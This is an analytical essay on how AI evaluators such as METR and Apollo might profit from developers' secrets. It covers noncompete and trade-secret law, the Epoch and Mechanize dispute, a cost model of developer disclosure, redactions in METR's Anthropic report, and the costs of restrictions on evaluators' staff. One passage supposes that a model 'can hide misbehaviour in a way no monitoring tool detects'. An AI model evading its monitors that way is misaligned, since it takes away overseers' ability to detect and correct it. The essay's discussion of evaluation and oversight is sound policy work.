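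General knowledge of this kind may be worth more than any single secret. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reported that the company's investors included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Bespoke Labs builds environments, which are practice tasks with tools and an automatic way to grade the result. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, described Plato, which makes simulated workplaces for AI agents. An evaluation has almost the same parts as an environment, and differs mainly in that its score goes into a report instead of back into the model's training. A skilled evaluator could therefore enter this business without taking anything from a developer.

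### Stopping the move itself

Because misuse is hard to prove, some employers ask courts to stop a former employee from starting the new job. In 1994 William Redmond, a manager who knew PepsiCo's plans for its sports drinks, left for Quaker Oats, which made Gatorade. A federal court kept him out of the job for about six months, and an appeals court agreed that he could hardly do it without relying on PepsiCo's plans. This reasoning became known as inevitable disclosure, and many courts have adopted it since, according to Trading Secrets' *No non compete maybe not a problem* (2024). An evaluator who joined a rival's training team would be in a position much like Redmond's.

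Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court may not order someone not to take a job. It may set conditions on the job, but only based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not "merely on the information the person knows". Fisher Phillips' *The DTSA and Inevitable Disclosure* reads this as an explicit rejection of the inevitable disclosure doctrine. However, Congress left state trade-secret law in place, as Holland & Knight (2018) noted, so a developer could still seek such an order in a state that accepts the doctrine.

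California courts don't block a job move on the ground that the employee would inevitably disclose trade secrets. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court let a sales executive move from one lock maker to another, because an order based on inevitable disclosure would have imposed a restriction he had never agreed to. California courts can still act against misuse of data. A federal court there issued the first decision under the federal trade secrets act. *California Federal Court Grants TRO Under New Federal Trade Secrets Law* (Shaw, 2016) describes the court's temporary order against a sales consultant who had allegedly taken confidential data to a new employer.

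An employer might instead ask for a noncompete agreement in advance, but California has made nearly all of them void since the nineteenth century. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to allow even narrow ones. It struck down a clause that barred Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm, from doing similar work for certain clients for 18 months after leaving, though he could have worked for anybody else. Since 2024 the state has also treated these agreements as unenforceable wherever people signed them. This could matter to Apollo Research, which started in London and announced a San Francisco office in May 2026. English courts enforce noncompetes they consider reasonable, so two Apollo employees doing the same work could have different rights.

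In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, tried to follow California by adopting a rule against most noncompetes. A Texas court blocked the rule that August, holding that the agency lacked the authority to issue it. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3 to 1 to drop its appeal. It formally withdrew the rule on 12 February 2026, according to Orrick's *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions* (2026).

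The Federal Trade Commission now challenges individual employers instead of defending its ban on noncompetes. Michigan Public's *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes* (2025) describes an order that freed nearly 1,800 workers at a pet cremation company from these agreements. Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner who voted against dropping the appeal, said this did nothing for "the engineer in Florida".

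In October 2026 Representatives Ro Khanna and Anna Paulina Luna proposed banning noncompetes for lower-paid workers. EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026) reported an income limit of $100,000, so the ban probably wouldn't cover most experienced AI evaluators. For now, whether a noncompete is enforceable depends on state law. J. J. Keller's *Federal Trade Commission takes steps to vacate noncompete rule* notes that some states ban noncompetes, while others allow them only for higher-paid workers or only if they are reasonable. An evaluator in New York might therefore have to honour an agreement that would be void in California.

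### Epoch AI and Mechanize

The best-known dispute about people leaving AI research for business had little to do with the law. It began in April 2025, when three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI trends and builds benchmarks, announced a company called Mechanize. They were Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch in 2022. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two planned to stay for "another month or so".

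Mechanize set out to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that would lead to "the full automation of the economy". It put the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total wages of the world's workers. Besiroglu said it would start with office work. Its backers included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*.

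Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, saw "approximate confirmation that Epoch research was directly feeding into frontier capability work". Epoch had already been criticized for being slow to disclose that OpenAI had supported one of its benchmarks, which OpenAI then used to promote its o3 model.

Some critics said the founders had betrayed Epoch's funders. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had given Epoch millions of dollars, which these critics believed was meant to improve understanding of AI without speeding it up. Others said the founders had broken trust. They argued that people talk openly to forecasters and evaluators only if they don't expect the conversation to be turned into a business, so people would now be less open with the colleagues who stayed behind. Milder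 critics pointed out that governments often make officials wait before taking related jobs, partly to avoid even the appearance of impropriety.

Barnett rejected all this. He said that no philanthropic money had gone into Mechanize and that, as far as he knew, the grant that paid for his work had never mentioned slowing AI down. He also said the founders did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from their previous jobs. One critic replied that "meaningful" could be interpreted broadly. The denial also didn't cover ideas and experience, which nobody could honestly promise not to use.

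Nobody showed that Mechanize used nonpublic information. Critics inferred it from the similarity between the founders' old and new work, but the founders' skills and Epoch's published research could explain that similarity equally well. Epoch publicly wished the founders luck, which would have been odd if it thought they had stolen information. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said that he personally favoured faster AI development, while some of his colleagues held other views. The episode shows how angry people can become about such a move even without any sign that secrets were stolen.

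Some people defended the founders on broader grounds. An Epoch employee argued that people will naturally use what they learn for purposes they think are good, and that AI safety would suffer if it relied only on forecasts from committed advocates. One of the founders thought AI able to do everything people can do was 30 to 40 years away. An organisation that hired only people who expected it within a few years would have excluded that view, and its forecasts would mostly have repeated the views it selected for when hiring. Another defender asked whether former OpenAI employees should use their experience only in ways that OpenAI would approve of. A general duty never to use information against its supplier's interests would silence former employees who criticise a developer's safety.

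These are good reasons not to choose staff by their beliefs, but they don't rule out limits on conduct. A rule against using a developer's training secrets applies equally to an optimist who wants to found a company and a pessimist who wants to bet against the developer's shares. The limits have to be clear before people accept the job, and Barnett had a point in objecting to an obligation he had never agreed to. They also have to be narrow. If joining an evaluator meant giving up any future in the AI industry, people enthusiastic about AI would go elsewhere, and the evaluator would end up with the like-minded staff that Epoch's defenders warned about.

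### Evaluators that sell products

Mechanize's founders set up a new company, but an evaluation organisation can also use what it learns in its own business. Apollo became a public benefit corporation because it thought this was the best way to reduce extreme risks from AI. It sells a monitoring tool, Watcher, and by May 2026 was hiring more people to work on monitoring.

Other evaluators began as startups. Haize Labs does red teaming, which means attacking a model to find out how it can go wrong. Its chief executive, Leonard Tang, said in Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* that he helped found the company partly because nobody could take the leading labs' safety claims at face value. He said somebody had to test models without "any sort of conflict of interest". Yet OpenAI paid Haize to test GPT-4o, and Anthropic was also a customer.

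Selling products can reduce this kind of dependence. Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year from each of two developers and $2 million from donors. If one developer drops it after a critical report, it loses 40% of its income. If it also earned $6 million by selling a monitoring tool to banks and hospitals, it would lose only 25%. The tool may also make its customers safer, and the evaluator may learn from their experience what goes wrong outside the lab. But product sales reduce dependence on AI developers only if most of the customers are not AI developers. A tool sold mainly to OpenAI would make the evaluator more dependent on OpenAI.

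The case against such products is that they reward evaluators for using their access privately. Suppose Apollo's staff discover at OpenAI that a model can hide misbehaviour in a way no monitoring tool detects. An engineer who knows this would naturally want to add a check to Watcher. That would make Watcher's customers safer, but it would also give Apollo an advantage over competitors that OpenAI never let in, and a reason to keep the finding secret. Nothing public suggests that Apollo has done this. One solution would be to let Apollo add the check only when it publishes the finding, so that other companies could protect their customers too. If OpenAI had grounds to delay publication because attackers could exploit the flaw, Apollo would have to delay the check as well.

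An evaluator could also find a weakness and then sell the developer a fix. American law bars audit firms from designing financial systems for the listed companies they audit, partly because the firms would later have to judge their own work. A similar rule would stop Apollo from selling Watcher to a developer whose monitoring it evaluates, but would let it sell to everyone else.

Developers sometimes invite testers to make commercial use of early access. Nathan Labenz, an AI researcher and company founder, tested an early version of GPT-4 and later published OpenAI's instructions, which Sherwood News quotes as encouraging testers to "explore and innovate on new potential features and products". Testers who did so misused nothing, since they had OpenAI's permission, but they had a head start over founders who didn't know what the model could do. The permission also created a conflict of interest,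 because a tester planning a product around an unreleased model has a reason to want it released on time, whatever the tests show.

### Three possible limits

A contract could list specific secrets, such as training methods (including failed ones), results from unreleased models, and plans for launches and computing power, and forbid an evaluator to use them for anything except the evaluation until they become public. In the earlier example, this would clearly cover both the recipe and the advice to start with method B, but the evaluator could still use her general sense of where models are weak. The main problem would still be detecting violations, though she and her new employer could reduce it by agreeing in writing which decisions she will stay out of.

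The list has to be specific. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce a trading firm's confidentiality terms because they were so broad that a former employee could hardly work in his field again, which made them amount to a noncompete. The list should also allow warnings about danger. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a court make an owner who sues in bad faith pay the other side's legal fees, and it protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to officials or a lawyer. But many dangerous model behaviours break no law, so the contract would need its own exception for reporting them.

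A restriction on the fields an evaluator may work in would be easier to check. For example, it might bar her from training models or selling training environments for a year. Anyone could compare her new job with the list of forbidden fields, without proving what she knew or used. But the restriction would also block people who use only their skill, and it would have stopped the Mechanize founders even if they had taken nothing from Epoch. The *Edwards* decision makes such a restriction void for an individual in California.

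A non-compete clause could work better for organisations than for individuals. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that restrictions in contracts between businesses are void only if they restrain trade unreasonably. A developer could therefore probably bar an evaluation company from selling it a monitoring tool during an assignment and for a year afterwards. A ban on selling the tool to anyone would be harder to justify and would take away the income that makes the company less dependent on developers.

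A paid cooling-off period would bar an evaluator from certain jobs for a fixed time while she still received a salary, which small organisations might struggle to afford. Six months would be long enough for most launch dates to pass and many test scores to go out of date. But method A might stay useful to rivals for another two years, so she would still need to be under a duty not to use that knowledge after the six months ended. The delay would also not stop her from revealing the secret in a private conversation on the first day.

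Payment does not make such a restriction valid in California. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the state's supreme court struck down a clause that ended a retired employee's pension if he joined a competitor. An employer can forbid its current staff to work for a competitor, but an evaluator can usually resign at any time. Developers might instead promise not to hire her. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), an appeals court refused to enforce a consulting firm's ban on a client hiring its staff, partly because the ban covered people who had never worked for that client. The court left open whether a narrower ban would be valid. Such promises have become riskier since 2024 because California law now expressly covers restrictions in contracts that the worker did not sign.

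Congress or the California legislature could remove the obstacle, as Congress did when it made senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they had overseen. A law for evaluators could apply only to people who have seen a developer's training records, and only to jobs training models at its rivals. They could still teach, work for the government, join another evaluator or found a company in a different field.

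## Whether labs share more with evaluators who cannot profit

One argument for restricting how evaluators use inside knowledge is that AI developers would then show them more. A company has good reason to hide its training methods from an evaluator it expects to take them to a rival, but it might show them to her if she couldn't use them. Nobody has tested this in AI. Developers seem to worry about evaluators carrying secrets away, but much of their secrecy is toward the public, and restrictions on private gain do little to change that.

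### The developer's choice

Suppose an evaluator asks for several items, such as test scores and training records, and the developer decides about each one separately. Sharing an item helps the developer if the evaluator finds a mistake, or if her report is more convincing because she saw the evidence. But she might use the item for private gain, or it might become public through her report or a leak. The developer gains by sharing if

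*B* > *qU* + *pD*

Here *B* is the benefit of sharing, *q* the chance of private use, *U* the loss from private use, *p* the chance of publication and *D* the loss from publication. A duty of non-use lowers *q* but not *p*, because an evaluator can obey it and still publish a finding or lose a laptop.

The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. They are based on the assumption that a non-use rule would prevent three-quarters of the expected loss from private use.

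| Item | Benefit | Private-use loss without the rule | Private-use loss with the rule | Publication loss | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores for an unreleased model | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Share | Share |
| Full training recipe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Withhold | Share |
| Evidence of what is speeding up research | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | Withhold | Withhold |

The rule changes only the decision about the training recipe. The developer estimates a 2% chance that the evaluator will use the recipe in a way that costs it $200 million, for an expected loss of $4 million. A 0.5% chance of a leak that would cost the same amount adds $1 million. Without the rule, the developer withholds the recipe because the total expected loss of $5 million exceeds the $3 million benefit of sharing. The rule reduces that loss to $2 million, so the developer shares the recipe.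 The rule would make no difference if the benefit were below $2 million, because the developer would withhold the recipe either way, or above $5 million, because it would share it either way.

The rule also has to work fairly well. If it prevented only a quarter of the private-use loss, the total would be $4 million and the developer would still withhold the recipe. Trade-secret law already deters some misuse, so only the additional deterrence from a new rule counts.

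Even a perfect non-use rule would not get the developer to share the evidence about research speed, because the evaluator wants to publish it and publication would cost the developer $10 million on average. If a redaction right reduced that expected loss to $0.5 million, the developer's total expected loss would be $1.3 million. The developer would then share the evidence even without a rule on private use, but the public still wouldn't see it.

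The model includes only the developer's own benefit, which is a serious limitation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that published evidence lets companies learn from each other's safety work, brings in outside scientists and shows which evaluators are competent. Most of those benefits go to people outside the developer. A developer may therefore withhold something it ought to share, whatever the evaluator promises about her own conduct.

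### Which private uses would hurt a developer

The evaluator in the earlier example made $24,000 by buying a supplier's shares, and that money came from other investors, not from Anthropic. A bet on a launch date might alert rivals to the date, and a trade in the developer's own shares might prompt an investigation. Either would harm the developer, but much less than a rival learning how to train a better model.

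Suppose the developer expects to lose $4 million from the evaluator's private use of the training recipe, with $3.9 million of that coming from the risk that the evaluator will join or start a rival and $0.1 million from trades and bets. A perfect ban on trades and bets would then reduce the developer's total expected loss from $5 million to $4.9 million, and the developer would still withhold the recipe. The existing bans on holding a developer's shares would also make little difference.

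Bans on trading are the easiest rules to enforce, but they would probably do the least to get developers to share more. Brokerage statements show an evaluator's trades, but nobody can check whether she drew on her knowledge of a failed experiment when she advised her new employer. Getting developers to share more is therefore a weak reason to ban evaluators from trading on secrets, though there are good reasons, including fairness to other investors.

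### What the developers have asked for

The most direct evidence of developers' fears comes from their negotiations with evaluators in autumn 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people who knew about the talks and said Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The companies had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had promised them editorial independence the month before.

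According to one of the two people, the talks covered two ways to prevent leaks. Employees of the developer might watch the embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one lab might have to stay out of others until her assignment ended. An observer could stop somebody from copying a file but not from remembering it, and might also make the developer's staff less candid in interviews. The second rule would keep an evaluator from comparing labs side by side, but she could still move to another lab afterward. Both proposals are attempts to lower *q* in the model, which suggests that at least some people at the developers think private use is a real risk and that existing contracts don't adequately address it.

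If the bar had applied to whole organisations, METR would have had to choose between the two companies, but by November it had agreements with both. A bar on individuals may still exist, and it would be more sensible because few organisations can do this work and some risks only become clear when somebody compares developers.

According to the Reuters account in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve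 whole reports.

Anthropic's distinction between old and new partners suggests that a good record can partly substitute for a formal rule. An organisation with no record might therefore gain the most access from a strict non-use policy. But an approval right limits what an evaluator can publish, so Anthropic could well want one even with a new evaluator whose staff had promised never to work for a rival.

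Developers have also described their concerns in less heated settings. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from frontier labs. They found that developers restrict access because of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the paper with Google's support.

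The paper lists seven risks of outside access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

A duty of non-use might deter a dishonest evaluator from exploiting a stolen model, but it would not prevent accidents or attacks by outsiders. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time, and propose both contractual and technical measures.

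METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that neither group got any sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. A developer worried about such attacks would want better security, however honest METR's staff were.

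The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, described its members' practices in a 2025 report on third-party assessments. The report says that assessors may be unable to replicate a developer's tests exactly if the methods depend on sensitive intellectual property or on infrastructure that the company cannot share securely. It also warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help people defeat them. Developers base the depth of access partly on an assessor's qualifications. The report favors secure, rigorous and independent assessors, and its description of effective assessments does not mention a promise not to profit.

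The two papers emphasize security more than private gain, but both predate embedded evaluators. An evaluator has little to offer a rival's training team after querying a finished model for a week, but much more after spending four months among the developer's researchers. The fear that Reuters reported may therefore be fairly new.

### What Anthropic showed METR but not the public

Anthropic shared information with METR for its November study of the company, but withheld much of it from everyone else. METR saw training metrics and forecasts for a future model, which would be very valuable to a competitor. Brinsa notes that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

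Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic said it wanted to keep competitors from using confidential details to speed up their own work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

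This looks like the third item in the model. Anthropic accepted the risk that METR's staff would misuse the information, but not the consequences of publishing it. If private use had been its main concern, Anthropic would probably have withheld the training metrics from METR. A stricter non-use rule would probably not have put any more of that evidence in the report.

That inference has limits. METR's contract may already contain a duty of non-use. If so, the study would show what such a duty makes possible. METR also had a track record with Anthropic that other evaluators lack. The published account gives little detail about the requests that Anthropic declined, and those are the cases where a stronger rule might have helped.

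Another reason publication worries developers so much is that their competitors read what is published. Cotra observes that researchers at AI companies study one another's papers and risk reports because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Publishing a training method therefore exposes it to every competitor at once, rather than to the single company that an evaluator might join.

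METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report* turned out differently. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in early 2026 and gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR was looking for misaligned behaviour in that study, whereas in the November one it examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and why. Evidence about that is much more useful to a rival. However, in November Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so the comparison can't show whether the subject or the timing made the difference.

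### What companies did after Regulation FD

Finance offers some measured evidence on how companies share information when the law limits who may receive it. Companies used to give favoured analysts and investors important news before everyone else. In October 2000 the SEC's Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure) largely ended this. A listed company that gives material information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, must now also give it to the public. The rule makes an exception for recipients who owe the company a duty of trust or expressly agree to keep the information confidential. A listed AI developer must follow the rule too, but it can still brief evaluators privately under a confidentiality agreement.

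Critics predicted that companies would respond to Regulation FD by saying less to everyone. *Managerial and Investor Responses to Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee, Matsumoto and Miller, 2004) tested this with conference calls about company results. It compared companies that had limited their calls to selected listeners with companies whose calls had always been open, since the rule forced only the first group to change. Companies became slightly less willing to hold calls, and the amount of information they released around the calls did not fall much. *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2003) compared periods before and after the rule and found a substantial increase in voluntary public statements about future earnings.

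Private tips did become less valuable after the rule. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010), in *Sell-Side School Ties*, studied analysts who had attended the same university as a senior manager of a company they covered. These analysts' recommendations on such companies beat their other recommendations by 9.36% a year before the rule, but the advantage almost disappeared afterwards. It persisted in Britain, which did not change its law at that time, so a worldwide change in markets is unlikely to explain the drop. Rules on confidential information can therefore change behaviour even when the information passes in private conversations.

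But Regulation FD restricts what companies disclose, while a non-use rule would restrict how evaluators use what they learn. These studies show what happens when the law stops companies from sharing information privately, whereas AI developers would be deciding whether to share more of it.

Rating agencies provide a closer comparison, because the original rule let companies keep giving them private information for ratings that the agencies would publish. *Informational Effects of Regulation FD* (Jorion, Liu and Shi, 2005) found that share prices reacted more strongly to rating changes after the rule took effect. Perhaps companies kept telling the agencies things they could no longer tell analysts. That would fit the idea that companies will confide in a recipient who publishes a conclusion and keeps the evidence secret. But the agencies may have learned no more than before, and rating changes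 may have moved prices more because analysts now knew less. The study could not observe what companies told either group.

Another study suggests that protecting secrets can make companies less open with the public. Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, used differences in when state courts adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which makes it harder for employees to take secrets to a competitor. After a state's courts adopted it, companies there revealed less about who their customers were.

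The same could happen in AI evaluation. Suppose a training method is worth $50 million to a developer while it stays secret, and there is a 30% chance that departing staff or evaluators will take it to rivals. Publishing the method would then cost the developer $35 million on average, because the secret might have leaked anyway. If a non-use rule cuts the chance of a leak to 10%, the average cost of publishing rises to $45 million. The developer would have less reason to hide the method from evaluators but more reason to redact it from their reports.

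### Trade secrets or reputation

A more sceptical explanation is that developers withhold information mainly to protect their reputation or share price. A finding that a company's safeguards failed could alarm customers, regulators and investors even if competitors learned nothing from it. In the model, that harm is part of the loss from publication, so rules for evaluators' staff would not reduce it.

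Anthropic's August risk report gives this explanation some support, because the company said only in the private version that the speed-up from AI might exceed twofold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Publishing that the speed-up might exceed twofold seems unlikely to have helped a rival train a model.

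It is also unclear what Anthropic would have gained by leaving it out, because faster progress might worry regulators but please investors. The company thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the shorter public version may just have been a clumsy summary.

OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research both protect and limit what Apollo can publish. As quoted by Mowshowitz, they let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But it may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could already redact trade secrets, so this condition must serve another purpose. It might prevent mistakes, since an employee can misremember or speak loosely. It could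 also keep a true but embarrassing remark out of the report, although Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

The November redactions fit the trade-secret explanation better. Anthropic largely removed technical details and left in METR's unwelcome conclusions, whereas a company that cared only about its image would have tried to remove the conclusions and might have left in the details. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. As the responsible scaling officer, he has an obvious interest in defending the decision, but his argument matches what the company removed.

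Still, the same evidence can be both a trade secret and embarrassing. Another of Reuters' sources said that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow its research. Competitors would want to know what those bottlenecks are, but the public would also want to know whether there are any. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but he supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would get the evidence to legislators whatever the company's reason for withholding it.

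### How to tell the motives apart

An evaluator could learn more about whether a developer withholds information to protect it from rivals or to avoid embarrassment by recording its requests and the developer's answers. The informative requests are those where the two motives would lead to different answers. For example, a developer concerned only about rivals would have reason to withhold settings that make training cheaper, but little reason to withhold a monitoring failure it has since fixed, which may be embarrassing but would help rivals little.

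Suppose an evaluator makes 30 requests for useful secrets and 30 for embarrassing facts, and the developer refuses 12 of each. The evaluator then adopts a strict non-use rule, with an exception for reporting dangers, and makes 60 similar requests under otherwise identical terms. If the developer now refuses only 4 of the requests for useful secrets but still refuses 12 of those for embarrassing facts, fear of private use probably caused many of the earlier refusals. If it still refuses 12 of each, the rule has not increased access. If refusals fall equally for both kinds, the developer may just have come to trust the evaluator.

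Someone independent would have to sort the requests before the developer answered them, or each side could classify them in its own favor. The evaluator should also record redactions separately from refusals. A developer that shows its evaluators everything but removes embarrassing facts from their reports is protecting its reputation, while one that removes only training methods is more likely protecting secrets. METR's table of redacted evidence is a good start on recording redactions. A count of declined requests, sorted by kind, would be a start on recording refusals and would reveal very little about what the requests contained.

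Another way to test whether a developer redacts evidence to protect trade secrets is to see whether it will release that evidence later. A training method loses most of its commercial value once rivals have found it or moved on to something better, so the developer should be willing to release most of the evidence after perhaps 18 months, unless an old method still reveals something about its current ones. If it still refuses to disclose an old safety failure that no competitor could use, it is probably worried about embarrassment.

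## What restrictions cost evaluation staff

Restrictions on private gain would burden evaluators' employees, whether or not developers shared more as a result. The burden varies widely from rule to rule. Asking permission before a trade might take a few minutes, while waiting a year to join a lab could cost a researcher more than two years' salary.

### Pay at evaluators and labs

METR's *Member of Technical Staff*, a recent job advertisement, lists a base salary for researchers of $285,548 to $503,116 a year. METR is open to paying exceptional people much more, according to its *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. In 2024 it offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", but the labs also pay in shares.

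Anthropic's compensation cost averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026 (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is about $1.28 million a year across all staff, not just researchers. At the November share sale price, employees' equity averaged roughly $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*).

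The $44 million is a poor guide to what an evaluator would get by moving to Anthropic now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains that it is a gross figure for options and restricted stock, so it doesn't subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options. It also reflects years of growth that a new recruit has missed, and at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. The yearly compensation cost is a better but still rough basis for comparison.

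### A year between jobs

Suppose a METR researcher earns $400,000 a year and has a lab offer of $1.28 million a year, but her contract makes her wait before she can start. The table shows what the wait costs her before tax, assuming she does no other work and the lab keeps the job open.

| Cooling-off period | Her income while waiting | Her loss compared with starting at once | Cost to the evaluator |
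|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, unpaid | $0 | $1,280,000 | $0 |
| 12 months on her old salary | $400,000 | $880,000 | $400,000 |
| 6 months on her old salary | $200,000 | $440,000 | $200,000 |
| 12 months at the lab's rate | $1,280,000 | $0 | $1,280,000 |

If three of METR's roughly 35 employees left for labs in one year, paying each $400,000 to wait would cost $1.2 million, which could otherwise pay three more researchers. A departing researcher's own loss could be larger if the offer lapses or the lab's shares rise while she waits, and smaller if she can teach or join another evaluator.

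A candidate deciding whether to work for METR would take this into account. If she thinks there is a 40% chance she will want a lab job after three years, a twelve-month wait at her old salary has an expected cost of $352,000, or about $117,000 for each year at METR. METR might have to raise her salary by nearly 30% to make up for it.

Studies of noncompete agreements, which California does not enforce, suggest that such limits affect pay and movement. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that job mobility rose by 11% and new hires' pay by 4% after Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015. *The Firm Strikes Back* (Marx, 2011) found that technical professionals who had signed noncompetes were more likely to leave their field when they changed jobs, which wastes some of their skill.

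The timing of notice seems to matter too. *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2021) surveyed 11,505 people. Those who learned about a noncompete before they accepted the job earned 9.7% more than similar people without one, while those who learned afterwards got no such premium. Better employers may give earlier notice, so this doesn't prove that notice raises pay. But it fits the idea that people can negotiate higher pay for a restriction they know about in advance. An evaluator that announced a cooling-off period after hiring would be restricting its staff without compensating them.

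Cooling-off periods can also distort what staff work on before they leave. Peña, Mineiro and Whelan (2014), in *Federal Ethics Rules and Their Impacts*, interviewed 28 people about how US government ethics rules affect the hiring of scientists and engineers. Interviewees said that some employees avoid work in their own speciality for a year or two before leaving, so that the rules won't restrict them afterwards. If a cooling-off period applied only to evaluators who had seen training records, some of the best evaluators might refuse to look at those records.

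### Selling shares and asking permission

Divestment, the forced sale of shares, costs most people much less. Suppose a new evaluator owns $100,000 of chip shares that she bought for $40,000. If she pays 25% tax on the gain, selling costs her $15,000 now. She would have owed tax eventually, so the real cost is paying it early. If she would otherwise have kept the shares for ten years, and both they and their replacement grow by 6% a year, she ends up about $8,900 poorer after tax. US federal employees can avoid much of this cost by postponing the tax with a certificate of divestiture, but private evaluators' staff can't get one.

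The rule is harder on people who cannot sell their holdings. Peña and colleagues give the example of recruits with stock options that a start-up controls. Former lab employees may have a similar problem. Fore reports that Anthropic's non-founder staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings. Someone who left for an evaluator under those terms might have to keep more than half her stake for some time, whatever her new employer's rules required. Curi reported in September that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR, so the case is plausible.

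Limits on a spouse's holdings can cost more than limits on the evaluator's own. If an evaluator's husband works at a lab and receives shares as pay, a ban on household holdings effectively forces him to give up his job or most of his income. Keeping her off evaluations of his employer would cost the couple far less. In one case of a family tie to a lab, a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson told Curi that he joined after the investigation ended.

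Preclearance, the rule that staff must get approval before they trade, takes little time. Ten requests a year at 15 minutes each would take two and a half hours. An occasional refusal is a greater nuisance when someone needs cash for a house, and she may also infer from the refusal that something is about to happen at the company.

### Avoiding AI shares altogether

A ban on all AI investments would close the loophole that lets an evaluator buy shares in a developer's suppliers, but she could hardly own an ordinary index fund without breaking it. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) reports that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in October. The 41 include eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. *The $42 Trillion AI Economy* (Hoffman, 2026) uses a broader definition and counts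 218 companies worth 62% of the index.

An evaluator with $200,000 of retirement savings in an S&P 500 fund therefore has about $97,000 in AI-related companies on the narrower count and $124,000 on the broader one. To avoid these companies, she would have to leave the fund, work out which definition her employer meant and hold a portfolio that leaves out half the market. She wouldn't necessarily earn less, since AI shares can fall, but she would be much less diversified. She might also break the ban through a pension whose investments she doesn't control. 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Bloomberg analysis, reports that more than 70 pension funds had about 44% of their share investments in technology.

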